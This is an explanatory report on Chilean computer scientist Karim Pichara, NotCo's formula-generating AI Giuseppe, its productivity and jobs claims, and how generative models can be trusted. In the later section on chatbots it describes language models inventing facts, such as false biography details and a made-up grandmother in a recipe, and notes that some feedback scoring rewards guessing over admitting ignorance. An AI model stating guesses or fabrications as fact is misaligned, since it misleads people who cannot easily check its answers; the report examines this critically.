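# Karim Pichara on generative AI, work and society

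## Who Karim Pichara is and where he has spoken about AI

Karim Pichara is a Chilean computer scientist and a co-founder of NotCo, a company that began by selling plant-based food and now sells artificial intelligence (AI) to food manufacturers. He was its chief technology officer (CTO) until November 2026, when he moved to the board, as Rivera reported in *NotCo redefine su estrategia para ser una plataforma vertical de IA* (2026). He gave his interviews about generative AI while he was CTO. Generative AI produces new content, such as text, images or recipes, from patterns it has learned in data. A large language model, such as the kind used in ChatGPT, is a generative model trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

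Pichara has an engineering degree in computing, a master's and a doctorate in computer science from the Pontificia Universidad Católica de Chile. The university's computer science department, DCC UC, says he also did postgraduate study in data science at Harvard. According to CompassList's undated profile, *Karim Pichara*, he worked at the Chilean university from 2010 and at Harvard from 2011, as a research associate in machine learning for astronomy. It is unclear whether he still holds a university post. A 2023 research paper lists him under the same affiliation as Domingo Mery, a member of the department's staff. But when the department announced a talk by him in 2024, it introduced him as a former student and the co-founder of NotCo, and did not mention a university post.

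NotCo came out of a conversation in 2015, when Matías Muchnick, then a vegan mayonnaise entrepreneur, asked Pichara whether he had ever imagined an AI that could formulate food. Pichara told Green Queen, a food news site, that he had to ask how anyone formulates food (Green Queen's *NotCo’s AI is Revolutionising the Food Industry* (2025)). CompassList dates the founding to November 2015, while Pichara was at Harvard. FEN UChile's *FEN Alumnus Matías Muchnick and NotCo Headline Forbes Feature on AI’s Role* (2026), an article by Muchnick's old faculty, names a third founder, Pablo Zamora.

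### The 2023 transformer paper

Pichara kept publishing in astronomy after NotCo was running. *Distinguishing a planetary transit from false positives* (Salinas, Pichara and colleagues, 2023) deals with the kind of data collected by TESS, a NASA satellite that looks for planets around other stars. TESS measures a star's brightness repeatedly to produce a series called a light curve. When a planet crosses in front of its star (a transit), it blocks a share of the light roughly equal to the square of the ratio of the planet's radius to the star's. That share is about 1% for Jupiter and the Sun, and less than 0.01% for the Earth and the Sun. Pairs of stars that eclipse each other, natural flickering and instrument faults can all produce similar dips, and there are far too many light curves for astronomers to sort by eye.

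Researchers had usually used convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the data. Each filter covers a short stretch, so the network needs many layers to relate distant parts of the curve, and Salinas and colleagues argued that it eventually becomes too large to be practical. They instead used the transformer, the architecture behind large language models.

The transformer's central operation is self-attention. The model converts each element *i* of a sequence into three lists of numbers: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It multiplies the query of element *i* with the key of every element *j*, scales the results, and turns them into weights *a*ᵢⱼ that are positive and add up to one. The new description of element *i* is the weighted sum of all the values, Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. The elements are pieces of words in a language model and come from a light curve in this line of astronomy.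 In both cases, two distant elements can affect each other within a single layer. *Exoplanet Transit Candidate Identification in TESS Full-Frame Images via a Transformer-Based Algorithm* (2025) says this suits the problem because a model that takes in the whole curve has a better chance of telling a transit from the star's own variability.

The main result of the 2023 paper was that a transformer given the transit signal and the star's properties can be a powerful way to detect transits, with some interpretability. The attention weights indicate which elements counted towards the classification, making it easier for a person to review the candidates. However, the weights only show which elements the model emphasized, and establishing why it classified a signal as it did takes more work.

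So Pichara had first-hand experience with transformers when he began giving interviews about generative AI. But the model in this paper only sorts signals into two classes and generates nothing, so the paper provides no evidence about how reliable chatbots are.

### What Giuseppe does

Giuseppe is NotCo's AI system for proposing and adjusting food formulas. Its founders named it after Giuseppe Arcimboldo, the Italian painter who painted human faces made of vegetables. Pichara told Green Queen that for the first version, he collected web data that he assumed could stand in for flavour and texture, and wrote an algorithm that generated formulas from it. The team then cooked the formulas at kitchen scale. He remembered that the results had "very crazy colours and flavours" and that the team liked them.

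NotCo's early aim was to imitate animal products with plants. Its milk substitute, NotMilk, contains pineapple and cabbage because Giuseppe identified the pair as a source of lactones, aroma compounds also found in dairy, according to *NotCo CTO*, an interview with Pichara in AgFunderNews, a trade publication on food and farming technology. Most of the work now is adjusting existing formulas for manufacturers who want a product to be cheaper, lower in sugar or compliant with a new rule, without a change in taste. The user enters the formula and the properties it should have, and the system proposes different proportions, new ingredients or changes to the process. Mathematically, this is optimisation under constraints, and it is difficult because the constraints interact. Removing sugar, for example, changes the texture as well as the sweetness. Pichara, whose company sells the software, argues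 that it handles such problems better than people who alter one variable at a time.

NotCo has since added tools around the formula engine. With Cramer, a Chilean flavour and fragrance company, it trained Giuseppe on tens of thousands of fragrance formulas, so that a user can describe a scent in ordinary language and get a formula. Pichara told AgFunderNews that this involves three layers: everyday words, perfumers' jargon, and knowledge of the molecules. Another tool, Concept Quant, is used before there is any formula. It combines what shoppers write on social media with a brand's values to suggest new products, according to FoodNavigator-LATAM's *NotCo opens access to its game-changing AI technology to speed product innovation* (2025).

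Giuseppe is generative AI by the definition above, and Pichara used that term even for the first version. He built it around 2015, two years before Google researchers introduced the transformer, so it did not start as a large language model. He did not name the current system's architecture in either interview. His practical experience is therefore largely with a system that generates recipes, where a cook can find mistakes by tasting the food. He often uses "AI" to mean that kind of system, so his remarks do not necessarily apply to one that writes text.

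### His public statements since 2023

The record is thin, and most of it comes from the English-language trade press. The only Spanish-language item is a DCC UC notice about "A fireside chat with Karim Pichara", held in the Auditorio San Agustín on the university's San Joaquín campus. The notice is undated but appears among the department's news items from June and July 2024, just below one about a law published on 4 July. Pichara flew in from the United States to speak to students interested in computer science, start-ups and AI. He described the stages of building NotCo and discussed the role of computer science in the world and its use in starting a business. The department summarised the talk without quoting him, and no recording has turned up.

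The AgFunderNews interview is undated too. It mentions an executive's departure in June 2024 (misprinted as 2014), and its other references to NotCo's business fit the second half of 2024. Green Queen spoke to Pichara by video call in late February 2025. He also appeared on a Food Matters Live podcast about using machine learning to match animal products with plant ingredients. That episode may well be from before 2023.

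| Date | Outlet | Language | Format | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted April 2023 | Salinas and colleagues | English | Research paper, as co-author | A transformer that separates planetary transits from false signals |
| About July 2024 | DCC UC | Notice in Spanish | Talk to students | Building NotCo; the role of computer science |
| June to December 2024 | AgFunderNews | English | Interview | AI for fragrances and food formulas; revenue forecast; work of fragrance experts |
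| Late February 2025 | Green Queen | English | Interview by video call | Origin and uses of Giuseppe; sales to manufacturers |
| Undated, possibly before 2023 | Food Matters Live | English | Podcast | Machine learning for plant-based substitutes |

Pichara talked about work in both interviews. He gave AgFunderNews a prediction about fragrance experts and told Green Queen that Giuseppe complements food scientists and chefs. Neither interview covers misinformation, deepfakes or the labour market in Chile.

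Some statements that are easy to attribute to Pichara came from his colleagues. In FoodNavigator-USA's *NotCo 2.0* (2023), Muchnick presented NotCo's plans and its ambition to build the "ChatGPT of food". In the AgFunderNews article, Aadit Patel, NotCo's senior vice-president for AI product and engineering, made the boldest claim, about doing in seconds what takes experts weeks or months.

### What NotCo sells, and the revenue forecast

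Pichara had a direct commercial interest in what he said about AI. NotCo develops or improves products for manufacturers, or lets them use Giuseppe in their own research departments. He named Mars, Mondelēz, Nestlé and Kraft Heinz among the customers, and told Green Queen how much the business depended on the software: "you don't have the technology, you don't have a business". The AgFunderNews interview followed the launch of the fragrance tool, and much of it is about what that tool can do. NotCo goes further than he did on its website, NotCo AI, where it promises AI that "doesn’t just assist, but redefines" product development. His seat on the board does not remove his commercial interest. His claims may still be true, but any figure he gives about NotCo's own product needs support from somebody who isn't selling it.

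Pichara told AgFunderNews that in the next three years NotCo's main source of revenue would be technology, software and services for other businesses, with food second. Counted from the second half of 2024, that period ends in the second half of 2027, so the forecast's deadline has not passed.

Green Queen reported triple-digit growth in early 2025 for the business he was betting on. A year later, the AI business had grown 300% in twelve months and was profitable, while NotCo's own food line was still losing money, according to QOSHE's *Meet The AI Company Food Conglomerates Call When They Want To Future-Proof* (2026), a repost of a Forbes article. The article also gives an estimate of $75 million in annual revenue, but it is unclear whether this covers the AI business or all of NotCo.

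The forecast depends on the AI business's starting share of revenue as well as on growth rates, and NotCo has not published that share. Growth of 300% means a fourfold increase, while the food line grows around 30% a year, according to the article. At those rates, if AI brought in a tenth of revenue at the start of the year, it would have ended the year at about 25%. If it brought in a third, it would have ended at about 61%. To reach half, it would have had to start at roughly a quarter.

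In 2026, NotCo began selling and closing its food operations. It sold its business in Argentina and Uruguay to the food group Molinos Río de la Plata in June, as Olmos reported in *NotCo vende sus operaciones en Argentina y Uruguay a holding de alimentos* (2026). By September it had sold Brazil and closed Mexico, and the Chilean operation had limited time to prove it could make a profit, according to Olmos's *NotCo continúa su repliegue en la región* (2026). The company confirmed the Brazilian sale but would not comment on Mexico for FoodBev Media's *NotCo sells Brazil operations to Ferrara, reportedly shuts down Mexico business*. Despite the sale, about 30 employees in São Paulo had contracts only until the end of September, according to iProUP's *La startup foodtech regional más conocida dejó de vender comida* (2026).

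In July NotCo also dismissed 16 people in Chile and the United States, including part of its scientific and culinary teams, to prioritise licensing its AI (Olmos (2026), in *NotCo despide a parte de los equipos científico y culinario*). On 30 November it told staff it would concentrate on selling licences and access to its platform. Rivera reported that Pichara's departure as CTO was part of the same reorganisation.

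Pichara got the direction right, and his forecast will probably come true, but it could do so for a reason he did not give. A company that sells off its food business will earn most of its money from software even if software sales stand still. He had presented the shift as the result of new partnerships with large manufacturers, and as late as February 2025 Muchnick was telling Green Queen about plans to expand the Latin American food line into snacks. Badal (2026) reported in *NotCo* that the company had missed its expected financial results and that this forced the change of strategy. If most revenue does come from business customers in 2027, the better test of Pichara's view will be how much those customers pay in dollars, because the 2026 sell-offs will account for much of their percentage of revenue.

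## Jobs, professions and productivity

We found no public statement by Pichara about jobs or professions in Chile. His remarks about work concern chefs, food scientists and fragrance experts at NotCo and its partners.

Automation means a machine does a task in place of a worker. Augmentation means a machine helps a worker do a task faster or better, while the worker stays in charge. Most jobs consist of many tasks, so a machine can automate several of them without eliminating the job. Productivity is output per hour of work, so finishing a project sooner doesn't necessarily raise it. If one person finishes a project in ten months and five people finish a similar one in two, the second project takes a fifth of the time but the same amount of labour. A firm that develops products quickly can still lose money on them.

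### What he has said about chefs, food scientists and perfumers

His earliest remarks appeared in Tech Brew's *The evolution of Giuseppe, an AI system that generates fake meat* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He called Giuseppe "an assistive technology", which he thought had to learn from its mistakes and teach its user something. At first NotCo had basically one chef, who cooked the system's recipes as they came out and suggested improvements. The company stored the recipes with the chef's feedback.

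By 2021 more than 20 food scientists and chefs were testing over 100 recipes a month. In Pichara's example, a scientist who wants a crunchier texture scans the food with a laboratory instrument, sets a target and tells Giuseppe which ingredients to rebalance, such as oil, starch and pea protein. He said this reached the target much faster than trial and error. This is a clear case of augmentation, because the scientist chooses both the goal and the ingredients.

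Pichara made his only prediction about a profession in an interview with AgFunderNews in the second half of 2024. He said AI would not replace trained flavour and fragrance scientists, but one senior fragrance expert might now handle 10 or 20 projects at once instead of three or four. In the same interview he said of NotCo's fragrance tool: "We have automated and streamlined the entire process." The two statements are consistent if "process" means drafting a formula, which would leave the rest of the job to the expert. The tool drafts a formula in seconds, and Pichara said this used to take days, weeks or even months.

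However, the tool accepts ordinary language, so its effect on perfumers depends on who uses it. A perfumer who asks for a first draft still controls the work, but a brand manager could use the same tool to avoid hiring a perfumer. Pichara's example is also about a senior expert. If trainees learn the trade by drafting simpler formulas, a tool that drafts them could leave fewer ways into the profession, which he did not discuss.

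A Green Queen reporter wrote in 2025 that Giuseppe "complements the work of food scientists, chefs, product developers" from the concept to the final formula. The reporter then quoted Pichara as saying that the possible combinations are almost infinite, so "you need an AI that guides you" to a prototype.

Giuseppe's effect on a manufacturer's staff depends on which service the manufacturer buys. If its researchers use Giuseppe themselves, the software augments their work. If NotCo develops the product instead, the manufacturer's own developers do less of the work, and NotCo's staff do whatever Giuseppe can't. Giuseppe can therefore augment workers at NotCo while displacing work at the manufacturer.

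### From years to months

The biggest productivity figure also comes from the Green Queen interview. The reporter writes that manufacturers can take three to five years to update a product and that NotCo's technology cuts this to three or four months. That would be between 9 times faster (36 months against 4) and 20 times faster (60 months against 3). The claim is in the reporter's own words, between two quotations from Pichara, and has no stated source. It probably came from him or from NotCo.

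That ratio is meaningful only if both periods end at the same stage. The three to five years presumably run until the new version is ready to sell. But in the same article Muchnick says that NotCo's joint venture with Kraft Heinz took three to six months to get from brief to prototype. If a prototype takes that long, three or four months will rarely be enough for a finished product. Updating an existing product may be quicker than inventing a plant-based one, so both figures could be right.

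Pichara told Tech Brew that you cannot claim to have a product until you can produce it at scale, because a recipe that works in the kitchen won't work unchanged in a factory. By that standard, the figures of three months to a prototype and three years to a product are not comparable.

| Source | What the figure measures | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tech Brew, citing NotCo's website | Developing a milk product, the first time and a later time | 10 months | 2 months | 5 |
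| AgFunderNews | Projects that one senior fragrance expert handles at once | 3–4 | 10–20 | 2.5–6.7 |
| Green Queen | Updating a manufacturer's product, end point unclear | 3–5 years | 3–4 months | 9–20 |
| Muchnick in Green Queen | Brief to prototype in the Kraft Heinz joint venture | No figure | 3–6 months | None |

The milk figure has a different problem. NotCo used Giuseppe both times, so the figure compares the company at an earlier and a later date. NotCo credited improvements in Giuseppe, but by the later date it had also already made a milk, hired more chefs and scientists, and bought laboratory equipment, any of which could have saved time.

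Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that updating a product takes 48 months, of which formulation takes 60%, or 28.8 months. If Giuseppe makes formulation ten times faster, it takes 2.9 months. The other steps, such as factory trials, shelf-life tests and packaging, still take 19.2 months, so the whole cycle takes about 22 months and is only 2.2 times faster.

If formulation is a share *f* of a cycle of length *T* and becomes *s* times faster, the new length is *T*(1 − *f* + *f*/*s*). In this example, even instant formulation would leave 19.2 months. To get from 48 months to four without changing the other steps, formulation would have to make up about 92% of the original cycle and then take no time. A tenfold speedup would not be enough even if formulation were the whole cycle, which would still take 4.8 months.

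If a complete update really takes three or four months, the later stages must be getting shorter too. Pichara says that Giuseppe helps there, for example by adjusting a texture so that it survives industrial processing. NotCo may also need fewer internal approvals than a multinational, in which case part of the speed-up is not due to AI.

### The comparison NotCo never made

Running similar projects with and without Giuseppe would separate these causes. When Green Queen asked about savings, Pichara said that without AI every project would have taken longer and cost "exponentially" more, and that NotCo would very likely never have reached a solution. He then admitted that the company had never compared an entire project with and without AI, explaining that it had been an AI company from the beginning and that all its work was connected to the technology.

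That is a good reason for having no comparison, and he admitted it frankly despite having a product to sell. But without a comparison, he had no measurement to support "exponentially".

He replied that discovery matters more than cost. Without the technology, he said, maybe NotCo would never have found the pineapple and cabbage formula for NotMilk. This is a reasonable point, because if software finds a good recipe that no chef would have tried, counting the hours saved will understate the software's value. But it would also take a comparison to show what chefs would have found on their own, and he acknowledges this by saying "maybe". A new recipe is also worth little to a company unless people buy the product.

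*NotCo: Creating Plant-Based Food Alternatives with AI*, an undated essay on a Harvard website, describes a plant-based "fish" recipe from Giuseppe that tasters find close but not quite right, so chefs have to modify it. The essay argues that Giuseppe gives NotCo no advantage if chefs could have produced the recipe alone in about the same time and for about the same pay, and adds that computer scientists are expensive.

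According to Food Matters Live's *Could AI solve our meat alternative challenges?*, Pichara led more than 50 people, including machine learning and software engineers, food scientists and chefs. None of the figures in the table include the engineers' labour. A measure of productivity has to count their hours, although NotCo can spread those over many products.

Manufacturers that license Giuseppe are in a better position to test it, since they developed products without it for decades. One could randomly assign similar briefs to teams with and without the software, then count everyone's hours until a factory batch meets the brief. Blind tastings would show whether the Giuseppe teams had also found better recipes.

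### Fewer developers or more products

If Pichara's fragrance estimate is right, a hypothetical fragrance house with 60 projects under way would need 15 to 20 senior experts when each handles three or four projects, but only three to six when each handles 10 to 20. To keep all its experts busy, it would need 2.5 to 6.7 times as many projects, and even more if each project also finishes sooner, as he expects.

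Some of that extra work might appear, because cheaper development makes it worthwhile to launch products for small groups of customers. Pichara told Green Queen that regulations change all the time and that manufacturers want to use less cocoa when it gets too expensive, so they have reasons to keep reformulating the same product.

But developers' time is only part of the cost of a launch. If it is 20%, again hypothetically, then making developers ten times as productive reduces the total cost by 18%. Manufacturers would have to launch ten times as many products to keep the same number of developers, which they are unlikely to do for an 18% saving. Supermarkets don't have the shelf space either. With gains as large as those in the table, packaged food manufacturers seem more likely to end up with fewer developers. Pichara could then be right that AI won't replace the profession, even if many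 developers lose their jobs.

### The evidence from Chile

Chile has had a similar argument about its whole economy. In *Automatización y el futuro del empleo en Chile*, Cea, Lueje-Seeger and Wachter (2024) argue against the government's national AI policy, which they call techno-optimist. They say it emphasises new jobs and higher productivity and plays down the possibility of a serious rise in unemployment. Pichara's prediction covers only one profession, but it has the same gap. Higher productivity protects jobs only if demand grows enough to absorb it, and he gave AgFunderNews no reason to expect that for fragrances.

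The Chilean study closest to his claims about speed is *Inteligencia Artificial Generativa, oportunidades para el futuro del trabajo* (2024). CENIA, Chile's national AI research centre, worked on it with the Labour Ministry, the training arm of the industry federation SOFOFA and academics from Stanford. They estimated how much generative AI could shorten tasks in Chile's 100 most common jobs, using data from Workhelix, an American company that breaks those jobs into more than 200,000 tasks.

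Emol's *Inteligencia Generativa, la herramienta que podría ser clave* (2025) reports that generative AI could speed up tasks by more than 30% in almost half of the most common jobs, and that this could add up to 12% to Chile's GDP. It credits the result to "a Stanford study", presumably this one.

This supports Pichara's general view that AI can make many workers faster, but the gains are much smaller than those he describes. A 30% reduction in time makes a task about 1.4 times as fast, while his fragrance estimate implies at least 2.5 times as many projects per expert. A specialised tool may well do better than the average across common jobs, but applying NotCo's figures to the Chilean economy would greatly overestimate the gains.

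The 30% is also an estimate of what is possible, and CENIA did not get it by timing people at work. It would lead to a gain of 12% of GDP only if workers used the time they saved to produce things people buy, and if their employers adopted the tools. Emol cites a warning from the World Bank and the International Labour Organization that digital gaps could affect up to 17 million jobs in the region.

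NotCo's record shows that completing tasks faster can do little for a firm's results, because a food developed quickly can still be expensive to manufacture or unpopular with shoppers. By 2021, Pichara was saying that the company's new products reached the market much faster than its first ones. Five years later, the company had missed its financial targets and was leaving the food business, as Badal reported.

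The job cuts of 2026 are harder to interpret. BioBioChile's *Mientras expande su negocio de IA* (2026) reports that the July dismissals included senior executives as well as scientists and culinary staff, whom Giuseppe was supposed to assist. But Olmos linked the dismissals to a new operating model and the need to become profitable, and did not report that Giuseppe had taken over anyone's tasks. iProUP reported that the jobs in São Paulo were at risk because the sale of the business did not include the local team.

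AI may have contributed to the cuts less directly. When a manufacturer licenses Giuseppe, its own staff can do the cooking and tasting, so NotCo needs fewer chefs. People who know the company told Badal that it had become like an AI consultancy for multinationals. A consultancy has to pay staff for every project, whereas a software company can sell another licence at little extra cost. This difference in costs gave NotCo a reason to cut its scientific and culinary teams even if Giuseppe could not do their work.

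## What generative models can do, and when to trust their output

A generated formula is a guess until somebody cooks and tastes it, and Pichara made tasting part of the method from the beginning. When NotCo cut its culinary team in 2026, it lost some of the people who checked the formulas Giuseppe generated.

### From web data to NotMilk

Pichara started by collecting whatever he could find about ingredients. He told Tech Brew that he had to gather their nutrients and physical and chemical features from papers and websites and put them into one structure. Patel, who joined NotCo a couple of years after its founding, said in The Spoon's *From Data Scraping to Discernment Layer* that the first versions relied on free data from the US Department of Agriculture.

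Such data describes what a food contains. Pichara assumed it could serve as a proxy for flavour and texture, which is true only if foods with similar measurements taste and feel alike.

NotCo then moved on to generating formulas, and its later patents describe the general method. In *Neural Network Method of Generating Food Formulas*, Pichara, Korsunsky and colleagues train a generator on combinations of ingredients, including each ingredient's proportion and features. Another patent, quoted in The Spoon's *Plant-Based Food Producer NotCo Granted U.S. Patent for Its AI Technology*, covers a generator that takes a target food and returns a matching formula with a score.

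In simplified form, let *m*(*x*) be the predicted measurements of a formula *x*, and *m*\* those of the target, such as cow's milk. The generator searches for an *x* with a small distance between *m*(*x*) and *m*\*. But NotCo wants *x* to taste like the target, and a small distance helps only to the extent that the measurements capture what people taste.

Even a good score will let through many bad recipes if there are enough candidates. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 formulas, of which ten taste good, and the score accepts 90% of the good ones and 1% of the bad ones. About 9 good formulas and 100 bad ones get through, so a chef would have to cook about 12 to find a good one. NotCo was testing over 100 recipes a month in 2021, so it could have tasted all 109 in about a month, and the generator would be useful even though most of its formulas were bad.

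The chef's feedback also improved the data. Each tasting linked a recipe to its actual flavour, which made the company less dependent on the proxy. NotCo then bought instruments that measure texture, viscosity and acidity. Pichara said the model sometimes needed new variables as well as more entries. This makes sense, because more data on sugar content would not show whether a food is crunchy.

NotMilk is the usual example of the method, although NotCo's first commercial product was a mayonnaise. According to The Batch's *Got Model?*, NotCo's scientists gave Giuseppe the molecular characteristics of cow's milk, and it searched a database for plant ingredients that together could reproduce them. Chefs made prototypes, testers rated their flavour, mouthfeel and appearance, and researchers added the ratings to the training data. This process led to pineapple and cabbage as the source of the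 dairy-like lactones.

Pineapple and cabbage are only part of the NotMilk recipe. The label reproduced in FoodNavigator-USA's *NotCo granted US patent for AI technology* (2021) lists pineapple juice concentrate fourth, after water, pea protein and chicory root fibre, and cabbage juice concentrate eighth, just ahead of "natural flavors". American labels list ingredients by weight, not by how much each adds to the taste. A blind tasting of NotMilk with and without the pair would show how much of the milky flavour comes from Giuseppe's discovery and how much from the added flavourings.

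### What he means by "unbiased"

Pichara told Green Queen that he made the first version without experience of food and that this was good, "because it was totally unbiased". "It" could mean the algorithm or his lack of experience.

Later in the interview he called it "super biased" for developers to rely on what they know, since they may have only a few hundred similar formulas to draw on. In 2022 he told Food Dive that NotCo has no preconceived notions about what a product should contain, and that its suggestions had surprised formulators with decades of experience. He seems to use "biased" to mean that developers' experience narrows their search.

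He has a point, since there are about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose ten ingredients from a list of 300, before anyone decides on the proportions. People can try only a tiny fraction of them and will start with something similar to what has worked before, so somebody who has always made milk substitutes from nuts or oats is unlikely to try cabbage.

But experience also rules out bad ideas, and NotCo soon looked for people who had it. Giuseppe initially lacked data on the plant molecules behind smell, taste and texture, according to *NotCo’s plant-based foods are on store shelves*, a profile by SOSV, one of the company's investors. Muchnick approached Zamora, who specialised in plant physiology, and Zamora referred him to another Chilean professor, Rodrigo Contreras, who significantly upgraded the system.

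The other kind of bias comes from the training data. EHU's *Limitations and errors of Artificial Intelligence*, a university guide to generative AI, warns that models may reproduce the biases, inequalities and gaps in their data. Giuseppe can have the same problem. If its database had no aroma measurements for cabbage, it would have had no molecular basis for suggesting cabbage as a source of lactones. Existing recipes reflect what people already cook. NotCo had basically one chef at first, so the earliest tasting notes recorded one person's palate.

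Every model needs some assumptions to predict anything about a recipe it hasn't seen. One of them here was Pichara's idea that web data could stand in for flavour. It is therefore wrong to call the algorithm "unbiased", though the word is fair if Pichara meant himself, since he had no cooking habits.

### What he has said about language models

Pichara's remarks on this subject are about connecting Giuseppe to ordinary language. We found no statement by him about hallucinations, the false statements that a language model produces as if they were fact.

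In the 2022 interview with Food Dive, he imagined food that tastes like falling in love. Giuseppe would connect the phrase with the words flavour specialists use, connect those words with molecules, and then produce a formula. He stressed that NotCo could not do this yet.

An error at any of these steps would spoil the result. If each of the three is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only 51% of the time. The first step may be the hardest, because people don't agree on what love tastes like.

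By the second half of 2024, he was describing much the same chain as a working product for fragrances. He told AgFunderNews that NotCo had developed scents that "evoke memories and emotions", such as the nostalgic smell of Christmas. NotCo's press release for the tool reported a blind study of 13 generated fragrances. Perfumers at its partner Cramer approved "several" as ready for the market at the first attempt. That is a real success for software that drafts a formula in seconds, but "several" is too vague to show how often it succeeds.

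Patel made a stronger claim to The Spoon, saying that tests could not distinguish Giuseppe's fragrances from those human perfumers made from the same brief. The strength of this evidence depends on the size of the tests. If judges could pick out the AI fragrance 70% of the time, then in a test with 13 pairs they would still miss the usual threshold for statistical significance (10 correct answers) about 58% of the time, and the company could report that nobody had told the fragrances apart.

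Neither test checked whether the scents evoke the intended emotions. To find out, NotCo could have people smell a fragrance and choose which of four briefs it was made for. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. For flavours, Pichara mentioned two that NotCo had developed with generative AI for a large American company, but much of that job was about reaching a target cost. NotCo has therefore partly overcome the limit he described in 2022. Giuseppe can turn a description into a usable scent, but there is no public evidence yet of a food that reliably tastes like falling in love.

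He named two other limits in 2021. The first was that web data was enough to start with but not to continue, a problem NotCo has largely dealt with by using data from its laboratories and from partners, such as Cramer's formulas. The second was the move from kitchen to factory, which he was still warning about in February 2025. Giuseppe helps with the adjustments, and by March 2026 NotCo's customers included Ferrero, Unilever and Grupo Bimbo, according to Muchnick's old faculty, FEN, Universidad de Chile. Such companies need recipes that survive mass production, so the fact that they are customers is some evidence that the help is worth paying for. Pichara also told Green Queen that new versions of "very iconic and famous products", reformulated by NotCo, would come out in 2025, but he didn't name them, so it is hard for anyone else to judge the results.

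### Why a chatbot's mistakes are harder to catch

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text "The capital of France is", a trained model assigns a high probability to "Paris", an example from Gómez Adorno and Balouchzahi's *Large Language Models (LLMs)*, lecture slides from Mexico's national university. Assigning probabilities to words is a much older idea than chatbots. *Un recorrido por los modelos de lenguaje*, by Bravo Márquez, traces it from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, to GPT-4.

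During training, the model (usually a transformer, as in the 2023 paper on planetary transits that Pichara co-wrote) estimates the probability *p* of each token given the ones before it. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of −log *p* over a huge amount of text. This makes the model assign higher probability to real text, but the formula doesn't measure whether the text is true. That hardly matters for the capital of France, because the right answer is also the most common one. But the birthplace of a little-known person may appear only once in the training text, or never. The model still supplies a likely city, and the sentence reads as smoothly as a true one.

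In 2023, the Chilean computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates found errors of this kind in a biography of him that ChatGPT had written. He said they were not easy to detect because he was the only complete expert on his own life.

Next-token prediction is only the first stage of training for today's chatbots, though Gómez Adorno and Balouchzahi call it "the entire training objective". Developers then train them further on feedback about their answers, and many chatbots can search the web before replying. Both can reduce hallucinations, but some kinds of feedback encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero, guessing raises the expected score even with a 10% chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance is above 75%. EHU describes hallucination as part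 of how generative models operate, which is fair, but how often it happens also depends on choices such as how to score answers.

Chatbots write recipes too, so the two kinds of mistake can be compared. Chefs who examined ChatGPT's vegan recipes for Gizmodo found that many seemed fine at first but had clashing ingredients or came out soggy. In Otago Daily Times' *Rise of the chatbot cook*, a cookbook author named Hayden looked at a chicken recipe ChatGPT wrote in her style and could tell from the ingredients that the honey and cinnamon would be too sweet. Both articles are about older models, so they are a poor guide to how often chatbot recipes fail in late 2026.

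Hayden also noticed that the introduction mentioned "Yiayia", Greek for grandmother, as if the recipe came from family memory. Cooking the chicken would reveal that the recipe was too sweet, but not that the grandmother was invented. Most factual answers also can't be tested by using them. The reader has to look them up elsewhere, and people often ask a chatbot because they don't know the answer. Some answers are easier to check, since a programmer can run code and a reader can search the original for a quotation.

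Tasting also misses things. The Batch reported that NotCo added vegetable protein to NotMilk to make it nutritionally closer to cow's milk. But a glass had 4 grams of protein, while the dairy milk that FoodNavigator-USA compared it with had 10 grams. A taster could approve the flavour without noticing the difference. Protein has to be measured in a laboratory, and shelf life and safety require other tests.

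NotCo has also automated some of the checking. Patel described a "discernment layer", which filters generated formulas by criteria such as cost, ease of production and consumer preferences, and lets experts correct the output. This saves time in the kitchen, but a filter that relies on the same data as the generator can have the same gaps. If both lack data on a bitter compound, the filter will pass a bitter recipe, and people will discover the problem only when they taste it.

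It is reasonable to rely on a generated recipe or a chatbot's answer when someone has checked it for the errors that would matter, using information the model didn't supply. Pichara's experience with Giuseppe supports trusting recipes checked this way, but it gives little reason to trust an unchecked answer from a chatbot.

### Misinformation and deepfakes

No public statement by Pichara has turned up about misinformation (false content spread without intent to deceive), disinformation (false content spread to deceive) or deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, videos or voice recordings of a person).

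In the same 2023 article, published in a Universidad de Chile magazine, Baeza-Yates described a possible future web that mixes truths and falsehoods, most of it not written by humans, in which AI increasingly learns from its own output. This would affect anyone who repeated Pichara's first step today. When he collected his data around 2015, people had written nearly all the recipes on the web. A new collection could include chatbot recipes that nobody has cooked, and a model trained on them would learn their mistakes unless somebody tested the food.
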